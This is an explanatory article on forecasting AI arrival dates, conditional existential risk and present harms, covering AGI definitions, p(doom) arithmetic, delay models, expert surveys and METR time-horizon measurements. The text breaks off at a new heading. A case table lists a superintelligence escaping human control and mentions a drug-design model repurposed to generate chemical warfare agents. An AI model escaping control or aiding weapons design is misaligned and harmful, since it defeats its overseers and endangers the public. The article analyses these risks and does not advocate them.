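# AI timelines, existential risk and present harms: how the three questions relate and how to keep them apart

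## The three questions and the terms used to ask them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, translating, diagnosing or planning. Public debate about its dangers turns on three questions:

1. When will AI first reach a stated level of ability, such as matching skilled people at most intellectual work?
2. If AI of that level arrives, how likely is it to cause a catastrophe, with human extinction as the worst case?
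3. Do the harms that AI does today matter more than the harms it might do later?

The question of timing is when a given kind of AI will arrive. Because the date is uncertain, an answer should spread probability over many dates, perhaps 10% by one year and 50% by a later one. Forecasters call this spread a timeline. The actual date will become known in time, provided people agreed beforehand on what would count as arrival.

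The question of danger also calls for a forecast, but a conditional one. The conditional risk is the probability that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe if it arrives, so it can be high for someone who expects advanced AI in a century and close to zero for someone who expects it next year. Many people instead quote a "p(doom)", their personal probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, often without giving a date or saying whether the figure assumes that advanced AI arrives. A p(doom) of 10% might come from someone who thinks advanced AI is certain to arrive and fairly safe, or from someone who thinks it is unlikely to arrive but deadly if it does.

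The question of priority is a comparison, and forecasts alone cannot answer it. The answer depends partly on facts: how many people a harm reaches, how badly it hurts them, and whether anyone can prevent it. It also depends on values. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) give the examples of whether people owe more to those alive today than to those who will live later, and whether the worst-off should come first. Two readers could accept the same estimates of timing and danger and still disagree about what to fund next. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that a government official and a venture capitalist with identical forecasts may weigh security against innovation differently.

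### What counts as AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work. Nearly every term in that definition needs to be more precise before anyone can forecast when AGI will arrive.

In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human. They later thought it might have been better to specify whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people have. One expert also replied that they could not say what a typical human is.

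Which humans a system is compared with matters as much. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes testing systems on ten faculties, including perception, memory and social cognition, against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of those people, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match nearly all of them. Either could be called "human level", and nobody knows how many years separate them.

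*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult, scoring it on ten equally weighted abilities from the psychology of intelligence testing. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%; both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The score leaves out specialised economic know-how, so the paper warns against reading it as a prediction of automation. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines it as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that his definition leaves out physical tasks such as moving about.

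Because there are so many thresholds for AGI to choose from, some people hold that it is already here. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither gave a definition, test or threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says AGI arrived no later than 2023, because the language models of that time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, still doesn't use the term for current systems because he thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), reports both views and distinguishes generality from level of intelligence, which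 the argument tends to conflate. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

The wording of a survey question can greatly change the forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, conducted in autumn 2023. It defined HLMI far more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of that by 2047. The survey also asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the 50% date for that was 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart.

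Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Respondents had to think about surgeons and truck drivers before they answered the question on occupations, which may have made them cautious. Some may have pictured physical work, or the actual adoption of AI, although the question told them to think only of feasibility. The 2016 and 2022 rounds of the survey also produced gaps of more than sixty years. The forecasts are three years old and predate most of what current systems can do, but such a large and persistent gap is a good reason never to repeat a forecast without its definition. Specialists also mix up the definitions, as when Sarma and colleagues, in one passage, attach Müller and Bostrom's milder wording to the 2023 figures.

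Even with a fixed definition, "arrival" can refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects the economy or security. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The earliest event matters most for danger, because a dangerous capability can do damage before many people have it and before any AI qualifies as AGI.

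### Superintelligence, catastrophe and present harms

Superintelligence is a higher bar still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, written in the late 1990s, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, defined it more loosely in its October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A machine that beat every mathematician and programmer but negotiated poorly might meet the institute's definition but not Bostrom's.

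Extinction is the death of every human being, but existential risk usually covers more. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who includes a collapse of civilisation with no recovery and a dystopia with no way out. They would restrict the term to extinction because most of the AI debate is about extinction. It seems better to keep the wide sense (extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects) and to say "extinction" when only extinction is meant. Someone who fears a permanent AI-backed dictatorship can then give a higher probability for existential risk than for extinction without seeming to contradict themselves.

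Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm that falls short of existential. The term has no fixed threshold, so a study has to state one, because a forecast of a million deaths is different from a forecast of a billion. Writers on both sides blur these terms. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns of the danger, appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, and that Aidan Gomez, a critic of such warnings, conflates existential threats with "long-term risks". Researchers on social harms sometimes also call a risk existential when it threatens a particular person or community, according to the glossary in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024).

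Present harms are the damage that AI systems already in use are doing to people and institutions, such as biased decisions about jobs or credit, privacy violations, and the spread of false information. The term covers damage of any duration, because "present" refers to the systems that cause it.

### Four dimensions behind "near-term" and "long-term"

Researchers often sort all this into "near-term" and "long-term" issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone went through published definitions of the two labels and found that they mix four different things:

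- capabilities, or how far the AI in question exceeds what exists now;
- impacts, or how far into the future the effects reach;
- certainty, or how well anyone understands the problem;
- extremity, or how large the harm could be.

A single author sometimes switches between dimensions. Miles Brundage's 2017 career guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. A problem that today's AI will cause in thirty years fits neither definition. All four dimensions are matters of degree. Four cases show how independently they can vary.

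| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring program rejects qualified applicants from one group | Today's | Immediate | High | Grave for the applicants, small for humanity |
| Such programs entrench inequality for generations | Today's | Very long | Moderate | Large |
| A malicious user turns a drug-design model to chemical weapons | Today's, and narrow | Sudden | Low for a mass attack | Up to mass death |
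| A superintelligence escapes human control | Far beyond today's | Permanent | Low | Up to extinction |

The entrenched inequality case resembles one of Prunkl and Whittlestone's examples. They ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could become irreversible, and they think the two-way split has led researchers to neglect such questions. Swoboda and colleagues describe the real experiment behind the drug-design case. In work from 2022, Urbina and co-workers took an AI system built to find medicines and had it generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them potentially deadlier than any known weapon. The certainty is low because much more than a list of molecules is needed for an attack, but the case doesn't require general intelligence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) goes further and says it is conceivable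 that AI could lead to human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence, though it doesn't estimate how likely this is.

The usual labels, "near term" and "long term", don't match the categories in the table well. Bristow and colleagues call both inaccurate because biased software will probably be around for decades and uncontrolled AI could do serious damage within ten years. They add that the labels slight people who work on "near-term" problems, who can sound short-sighted while their "long-term" colleagues sound far-sighted.

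### Positions that hold together, and the two camps

Timing, danger and priority are separate questions, so an answer to one leaves the others open. At least four combinations of answers are coherent, and identifiable people hold each one or a view close to it.

*Soon and dangerous.* Epoch AI, a research group, checked how well a set of forecasters had predicted AI progress in 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was a more than 10% chance that it would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction.

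*Soon and safe.* A person can expect AGI within a few years and think that developers will keep it under control, or that it will have no tendency to escape. By Agüera y Arcas's low bar, AGI arrived years ago and has not caused human extinction. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

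Superintelligent AI could be both distant and dangerous. If controlling it is a hard enough problem, there is reason to start work early even if its arrival is far off. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argues that such a machine would be dangerous without assuming that it is close, and its critic Oren Etzioni missed this point.

*Worried about both present and future harms.* Jan Brauner and Alan Chan made this case in *Time* in 2023, in an essay that Bristow and colleagues cite. The survey fits it too. More than half of the respondents thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted about each of six scenarios, including false information and worsening inequality, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. (These totals do not reveal how many individuals held both views.)

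A fifth person may expect neither early arrival nor much danger, and may or may not care about biased hiring software.

The popular picture includes only two of these people. It took hold in 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers replied that the letter focused on speculative risks and ignored harms the industry was already causing. Commentators began to describe an "ethics" camp, which cares about bias and power and dismisses the hype about AI, and a "safety" or "alignment" camp, which believes it and fears extinction.

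Bristow and colleagues accept that the stereotypes have some basis. People near the alignment end think uncontrollable AI much more likely, and their research agenda leans towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations. People near the ethics end prioritise those who carry the heaviest burdens now. But the paper also lists groups that belong to neither side, such as computer-security professionals, open-source developers and the "e/acc" movement, which wants AI built faster. The two supposed camps also overlap, since both want robust regulation and doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously. The paper gives examples of people who fit neither stereotype but doesn't estimate how many there are.

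More seriously, each camp's name implies both a forecast and a moral priority. A reader who hears that someone is "in safety" will guess that person's timeline, estimate of conditional risk and opinion of bias research, and may get all three wrong. People then start to hear evidence about timelines as an attack on their values.

### What a claim needs before anyone can test it

"AI threatens humanity" and "AGI is here" are too vague to be right or wrong. A claim becomes testable once it specifies which system, by what date, what outcome, under what conditions, and compared with what.

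The system includes the software around the model. The AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI explores unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. OpenAI says a stronger internal model, not Astra, generated its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that it then used Astra to formalise and check the proof. The proof had not yet had outside scrutiny when the AGI Society wrote.

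The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) offers a good model for specifying date, outcome and comparison. It asked its panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition is useful because every number in it is specific enough to dispute.

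The conditions attached to a forecast are easy to overlook. Grace and colleagues told respondents to answer the HLMI question assuming that science continues without major disruption. A forecaster who expects a war or a ban on AI training should give an earlier date under that assumption than without it.

Claims about present harm need the same five details. "AI makes hiring unfair" might refer to a particular program, used over the past year at firms that let it reject people without review, with unfairness measured by the share of qualified applicants it turns away. The claim still needs a comparison, because the program may be less fair than an ideal process but fairer than the recruiters it replaced, and those two findings call for different remedies.

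## How arrival date and danger combine into one probability

The chance that AI causes a catastrophe by a given year depends on when advanced AI arrives and on how dangerous it is once it does. A standard rule of probability combines the two:

*P*(*T*) = Σ *a*(*t*) × *r*(*t*) + *b*(*T*)

- *T* is the year in which the forecast ends, such as 2050 or 2100.
- *P*(*T*) is the probability that AI causes the catastrophe by the end of year *T*.
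- *t* stands for each year from now up to *T*, and Σ means adding up the results for all those years.
- *a*(*t*) is the probability that AI first reaches the stated level in year *t*. These yearly probabilities together make up the timeline.
- *r*(*t*) is the conditional risk: the probability that the catastrophe happens by *T* if AI reaches the level in year *t*.
- *b*(*T*) is the probability that less advanced AI causes the catastrophe by *T*, before any system reaches the stated level.

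Raising the level moves risk from the sum to *b*. A catastrophe that AGI causes before superintelligence arrives counts in the sum if the level is AGI, but under *b* if the level is superintelligence. Forecasters can break *r* down further, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did with a chain of premises.

People often leave *b* out, which is more reasonable for extinction than for smaller catastrophes. In *Prioritizing risks from AI* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% if business continued as usual. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Financial losses alone could meet that threshold, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of mass death or extinction. Some of the experts may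 also have expected AGI within the five years, and if so, part of their probability belongs in the sum.

### What an undated p(doom) leaves out

Three hypothetical forecasters are asked about extinction. To keep the arithmetic simple, each ignores *b* and thinks the conditional risk is the same whenever AGI arrives.

| Forecaster | AGI within ten years | Conditional risk | Extinction within ten years |
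|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| B | 15% | 80% | 12% |
| C | 15% | 20% | 3% |

A and B both report 12%, but for opposite reasons, so they would respond differently to the same news. If a company built AGI tomorrow, A's estimate would rise to 20% and B's to 80%. If progress stalled for a decade, both ten-year estimates would fall towards zero, but B would still fear the eventual arrival of AGI far more than A would.

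C's 3% is low partly because it covers only ten years. If C also thinks AGI has a 90% chance of arriving within a century, C's probability of extinction over the century is 90% × 20%, or 18%. The figure rises only because the end date is later, not because C has become more pessimistic. If A and B also give AGI a 90% chance of arriving within a century, their figures become 18% and 72%, so A, who agreed with B over ten years, agrees with C over a hundred.

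If someone asks C for a p(doom) without giving a date or a condition, C could honestly answer 3%, 18% or 20%. A listener who compares C's 20% (given arrival) with A's 12% (within ten years) will conclude that C is more worried, even though A and C consider AGI equally dangerous and C expects it later.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a real disagreement of this kind. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together eleven people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe and eleven experts who feared it would. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%.

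Their timelines for powerful AI could not explain the gap. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Dividing each group's risk by its chance of arrival gives a conditional risk of roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. (This ignores *b*, and medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.)

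The disagreement looks much more like one about timing when a different threshold is used. The institute also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the world. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The groups are closer here partly because the period is longer and partly because the question covers more outcomes, so the sceptics' answers can't be read as the same extinction forecast with a later date.

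*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists' expectations for growth, employment and inequality. Most of their disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would exist. The result is about the economy, not catastrophe, but it is another reason to ask for *a* and *r* separately.

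### Does the date change the danger?

The three invented forecasters treated *r* as constant, and some people who fear superintelligence think this is close to the truth. They think it makes little difference whether superintelligence arrives in five years, in twenty, or after another slump in AI research. They argue that nobody knows how to build something smarter than people without endangering everyone, and that work on the problem can start today, so the only question about timing that matters is whether superintelligence will arrive within the lifetime of people now living. This view has a practical advantage, because someone who scoffs at a five-year forecast may readily accept that superintelligence will arrive within their lifetime.

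The argument is a good reason to take a distant danger seriously, but it works less well as a claim about the size of the danger, because a later arrival leaves more time to prepare. Researchers would have more years to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its designers intend, and governments would have more years to write rules and train inspectors. Slower plans could also succeed. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses genetically enhancing human intelligence so that more capable people can manage the transition, but the first such researchers would probably come too late if AI progress is fast. The date also affects which research is worth doing. If superintelligence is close, it will probably use methods like today's, so experiments on current systems are more likely to apply to it.

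Extra time can also increase the danger. As computing gets cheaper, more organisations can afford to build a dangerous system, including small ones with no safety staff, and coordinating them becomes harder. The 2022 paper calls an abundance of cheap, powerful hardware a "hardware overhang" and argues that it would be harmful on balance. A war between major powers could wreck cooperation in the meantime. AI methods might also change, so that years of safety research would have focused on the wrong kind of system. So *r* could fall with time, rise with it, or fall for a while and then rise.

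### The 2022 delay model

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses a distinction between state risks and step risks, taken from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, to work out whether a delay is worthwhile. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world remains in a vulnerable condition. For example, each year without a defence against large asteroids adds a little more chance that one will hit. A step risk comes all at once, from a single event such as the creation of the first superintelligence. The paper assumes that total risk stops rising after that creation, either because a catastrophe has happened or because a well-aligned superintelligence can prevent all other catastrophes.

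Delaying AI gives people more time to reduce its step risk, but leaves them exposed to other risks in the meantime. Another year of delay lowers the total risk if that year's alignment research reduces the risk from AI by more than the year adds in other risks.

The paper's author had to guess both the initial risk and how quickly research would lower it. Toby Ord had put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe this century at about 10%, assuming that people worked hard to prevent one. The paper's author thought the danger might be 90% or more with no alignment work at all, and chose 50% for a superintelligence built in 2022 because researchers had done some work by then, but not much. The author also guessed that each year of research would lower the risk by one percentage point, which would take it to zero in fifty years.

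The estimate of the risk from delay also comes from Ord. He put the existential risk over a century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and about 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and for all natural risks together. Together these come to around 0.003% a year, about 1/300 of the assumed benefit of a year's research. On these figures alone, delay is clearly worthwhile. The author suggests that even a thousand-year delay would add no significant state risk, but at 0.003% a year it would add about 3%, which seems significant for an existential risk.

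Risks from other new technologies weaken the case for delaying AI. Ord gave a 1 in 30 chance this century of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from dangers nobody has foreseen, and 1 in 50 from other human-made risks. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is about 8%, not far below his 10% for AI. An aligned superintelligence might protect humanity from these risks, which is a reason to want it before the other technologies arrive. The author still thinks another year of delay would probably help, but not hundreds of years. The author would prefer to slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones.

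### How much depends on the guesses

If the risk falls by one point a year, waiting is the better choice at first whether the risk starts at 50% or 10%. The lower starting point shortens the useful delay from fifty years to ten.

The rate of progress on alignment matters much more. The author defends rough guesses on the grounds that existential risks differ by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough. That holds for comparisons with asteroids and nuclear war, but not with engineered pandemics and the other new technologies. Spread evenly over a century, their 8% risk comes to about 0.08 percentage points a year, about a twelfth of the assumed progress on alignment. If alignment research went ten times more slowly than the author guessed, a year's delay would add nearly as much risk from these technologies as it removed from AI. If most of the 8% fell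 within two decades, each year of delay in that period would add around 0.4 points.

The risk from AI may also fall by a proportion each year instead of a fixed number of points, as researchers solve the easy problems and reach the hard ones. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* makes this assumption. Call the proportion *k*, the current risk from AI *r*, and the yearly chance that something else causes extinction *h*. Waiting another year improves the chance of a safe launch by about *k* × *r*. It costs about *h* × (1 − *r*), because an extinction from another cause only takes away a good future in the cases where AI would have gone well. The two are equal when

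*r* = *h* ÷ (*h* + *k*)

It is best to launch as soon as the risk from AI is at or below that level. With *k* at 10% and *h* at 0.1%, that level is about 1%. The following table applies the same rule to a superintelligence that starts with a 50% risk.

| Other extinction risk per year (*h*) | Yearly fall in AI risk (*k*) | AI risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 10% | 0.03% | 74 years |
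| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 39 years |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 118 years |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 17 years |
| 1% | 2% | 33% | 20 years |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | None |

So the best delay can be anything from zero to more than a century, and nobody has measured *h* or *k*. Across the table, faster safety research lowers the risk worth accepting, and greater danger from other sources raises it.

The model implies that a government competing with others may launch too early. A government that fears for its own survival, for example because of nuclear war, will use a higher *h* than is right for humanity as a whole. If it puts its own yearly risk at 1% while humanity's is 0.1%, it should be willing to launch once the danger from launching falls to 9%, though everyone else would want it to wait until that danger falls to 1%. A safety technique that cut the danger from 15% to 5% could then do harm, because the government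 would want to launch while the danger was still too high for the rest of the world.

Both models assume that safety progress comes with time. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that progress will be fastest just after the real system exists, when researchers can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid gains, perhaps a year of fast ones, several years at the pre-AGI pace, and very slow progress after that. A short pause once the system exists could therefore be worth more than a much longer delay before it. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

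Bostrom's case for speed also depends on counting only people who are already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching it now and never, launching gives them a longer expected life as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40.

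This choice changes the simple model's results considerably. If *h* is the ordinary death rate of about 1 in 40 a year instead of the extinction rate, and *k* is still 10%, the acceptable risk rises to 20% and the wait when risk starts at 50% falls to about nine years. Someone who counts future generations could accept all of Bostrom's forecasts and still want to wait decades longer, because the deaths of people now living do not end humanity. Bostrom leaves that analysis for later work.

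### What forecasters expect if AI progress is slow or rapid

The delay models derive their results from a set of guesses. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, instead asked people to forecast the danger under different rates of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the survey's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

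The main question was about an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years, which would now mean more than 800 million deaths. These were the median experts' forecasts:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Karger and colleagues also used slow and rapid scenarios in their survey. In their slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In their rapid scenario, it does years of research in months or days, and its robots can help in any home or factory.

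If progress is rapid, the forecast is about twelve times as high for 2030 and five times as high for the later dates. The experts who gave reasons, whether optimistic or pessimistic, agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether the deaths would ever reach 10% of humanity, with some expecting smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

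The fall from 10% to 2% probably also means that the experts think a later arrival is safer. The slow scenario describes only the world in 2030, and AI could still become far more capable later in the century. In the previous wave, the median expert told the Forecasting Research Institute that AGI had an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with 2050 as the median year if it did. If AGI were equally dangerous whenever it arrived, the fall would imply only about a one in five chance of AGI by 2100 in the slow scenario, which is hard to reconcile with 80% overall. Some of the fall, though, arises because AI arriving in 2070 would have only thirty years to cause a catastrophe before the forecast ends.

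Forecasters also estimated the probability of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. The median expert put it at 15% by 2100 if progress is rapid. The institute calculated AI's share of each person's total, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in every other route to catastrophe, so a war or pandemic without AI is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share thought the other dangers were substantial on their own.

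Forecasts of a much smaller disaster were far higher. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage. The superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 and an even chance of coming by 2035. Multiplying these by 62% gives the experts an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The forecasters thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. None of these needs AGI, so most of this probability belongs in *b*. A single transport accident could also meet the threshold, so the 62% should not be used in an argument about extinction.

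The other questions in the wave covered crime, democracy and regulation:

- *Cybercrime.* Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.
- *Democracy.* Two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, now count as authoritarian. With rapid progress, experts gave about a 25% chance that at least two more would join them by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three would.
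- *Government restrictions.* Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This did not count, because the company had already released them.

If governments do start to restrict releases, they might also change *r*, and this is one way that extra years could make AI safer.

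### Why a conditional forecast doesn't prove a cause

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* explains that the probability of A when you observe B can differ from the probability of A when you bring B about. The LEAP forecasts are of the first kind, because they estimate the chance of catastrophe if we learn that AI progress was slow. They therefore don't show that deliberately slowing AI down would cut the chance of catastrophe this century from 10% to 2%.

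*Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* illustrates this with an invented law about clothing. Traders give a boom in sales of Crocs, a brand of rubber shoe, a 10% chance if the president passes the law and a 5% chance if he doesn't. The law might still have no effect on sales. The president may be waiting for early signs of a boom before he passes it, in which case the early sales explain both the law and the boom.

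Rapid AI progress and catastrophe could also have common causes. An arms race might push companies both to build AI faster and to skip safety tests. Slowing those companies down without ending the rivalry might then reduce the danger by much less than eight points. On the other hand, if rapid progress is more likely in a rich and peaceful world, that world may also be better at handling dangerous technology, and the forecasts would then understate the harm that speed itself does. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that its scenarios help to "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress.

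The cause of a slowdown matters for the same reason. Either a treaty with inspections or a war that destroyed chip factories could hold AI to the slow scenario until 2030. But the treaty would give governments some practice cooperating by the time advanced AI arrived, whereas the war would leave them enemies.

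## Evidence on when advanced AI will arrive

Forecasters estimate the yearly probabilities *a*(*t*) from three main kinds of evidence: trends in what AI can do, expert judgement, and models of what goes into building AI, such as computing power.

Forecasters can estimate when advanced AI will arrive by scoring successive AI systems on one scale, fitting a line to the scores and finding when the line reaches a level they think counts as advanced AI. Surveys instead ask experts directly for years or probabilities, and the organisers usually report the median answer.

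An input model compares what advanced AI would need, such as computing power, with how fast the supply is growing. If AGI needs a thousand times as much computing power as the largest training run so far, and the power available grows tenfold each year, AGI is three years away. If it needs a million times as much, it is six years away. Nobody knows the true requirement. More elaborate models also account for AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. In its February progress report, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, mentions one such model by a METR researcher. The model simplifies the earlier AI Futures Model and estimates when AI research will be almost fully automated.

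The three kinds of evidence overlap a good deal. Experts have seen the trend charts, and modellers use the same charts to set their starting points, so a mistake in the charts can affect all three.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, whose paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. This is how long people typically take to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

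METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks as fast as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. If nobody has tried the task or succeeded at it, a researcher estimates its length. In early 2026, METR used about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours.

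Each AI then attempts every task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. It fits this curve to the results:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

- *p* is the AI's predicted chance of success.
- *t* is the time the task takes a person.
- *h* is the 50% time horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*.
- *β* is the slope, or how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

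If an AI has a 50% horizon of *h* and a slope of *β*, its 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which is always shorter than *h*. For example, an AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person needs for the task, not the time an AI can work alone, as people often assume. The AI is usually several times faster. Its success rate also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

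The human times also come from people as new to the project as a freelancer would be. An employee who knows the code might finish the same job much sooner.

### The results of November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizons METR measures are doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. The 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Those two figures alone give a doubling every 4.2 months, but they come from different tasks. METR needed the new tasks because its old ones could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

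Any one model's horizon is quite uncertain. In early March, after correcting a mistake that had made recent horizons too long, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Later that month, in an analysis of its own methods, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Separately, counting the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes cut it to 9 hours, even though a model that passed those tasks would be better. Without those odd failures, the fitted curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

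Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the doubling time less than they affect the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for these errors and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Changing the tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the horizon's growth in a year from about tenfold to about seventeenfold.

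### Extending the trend to a year of work

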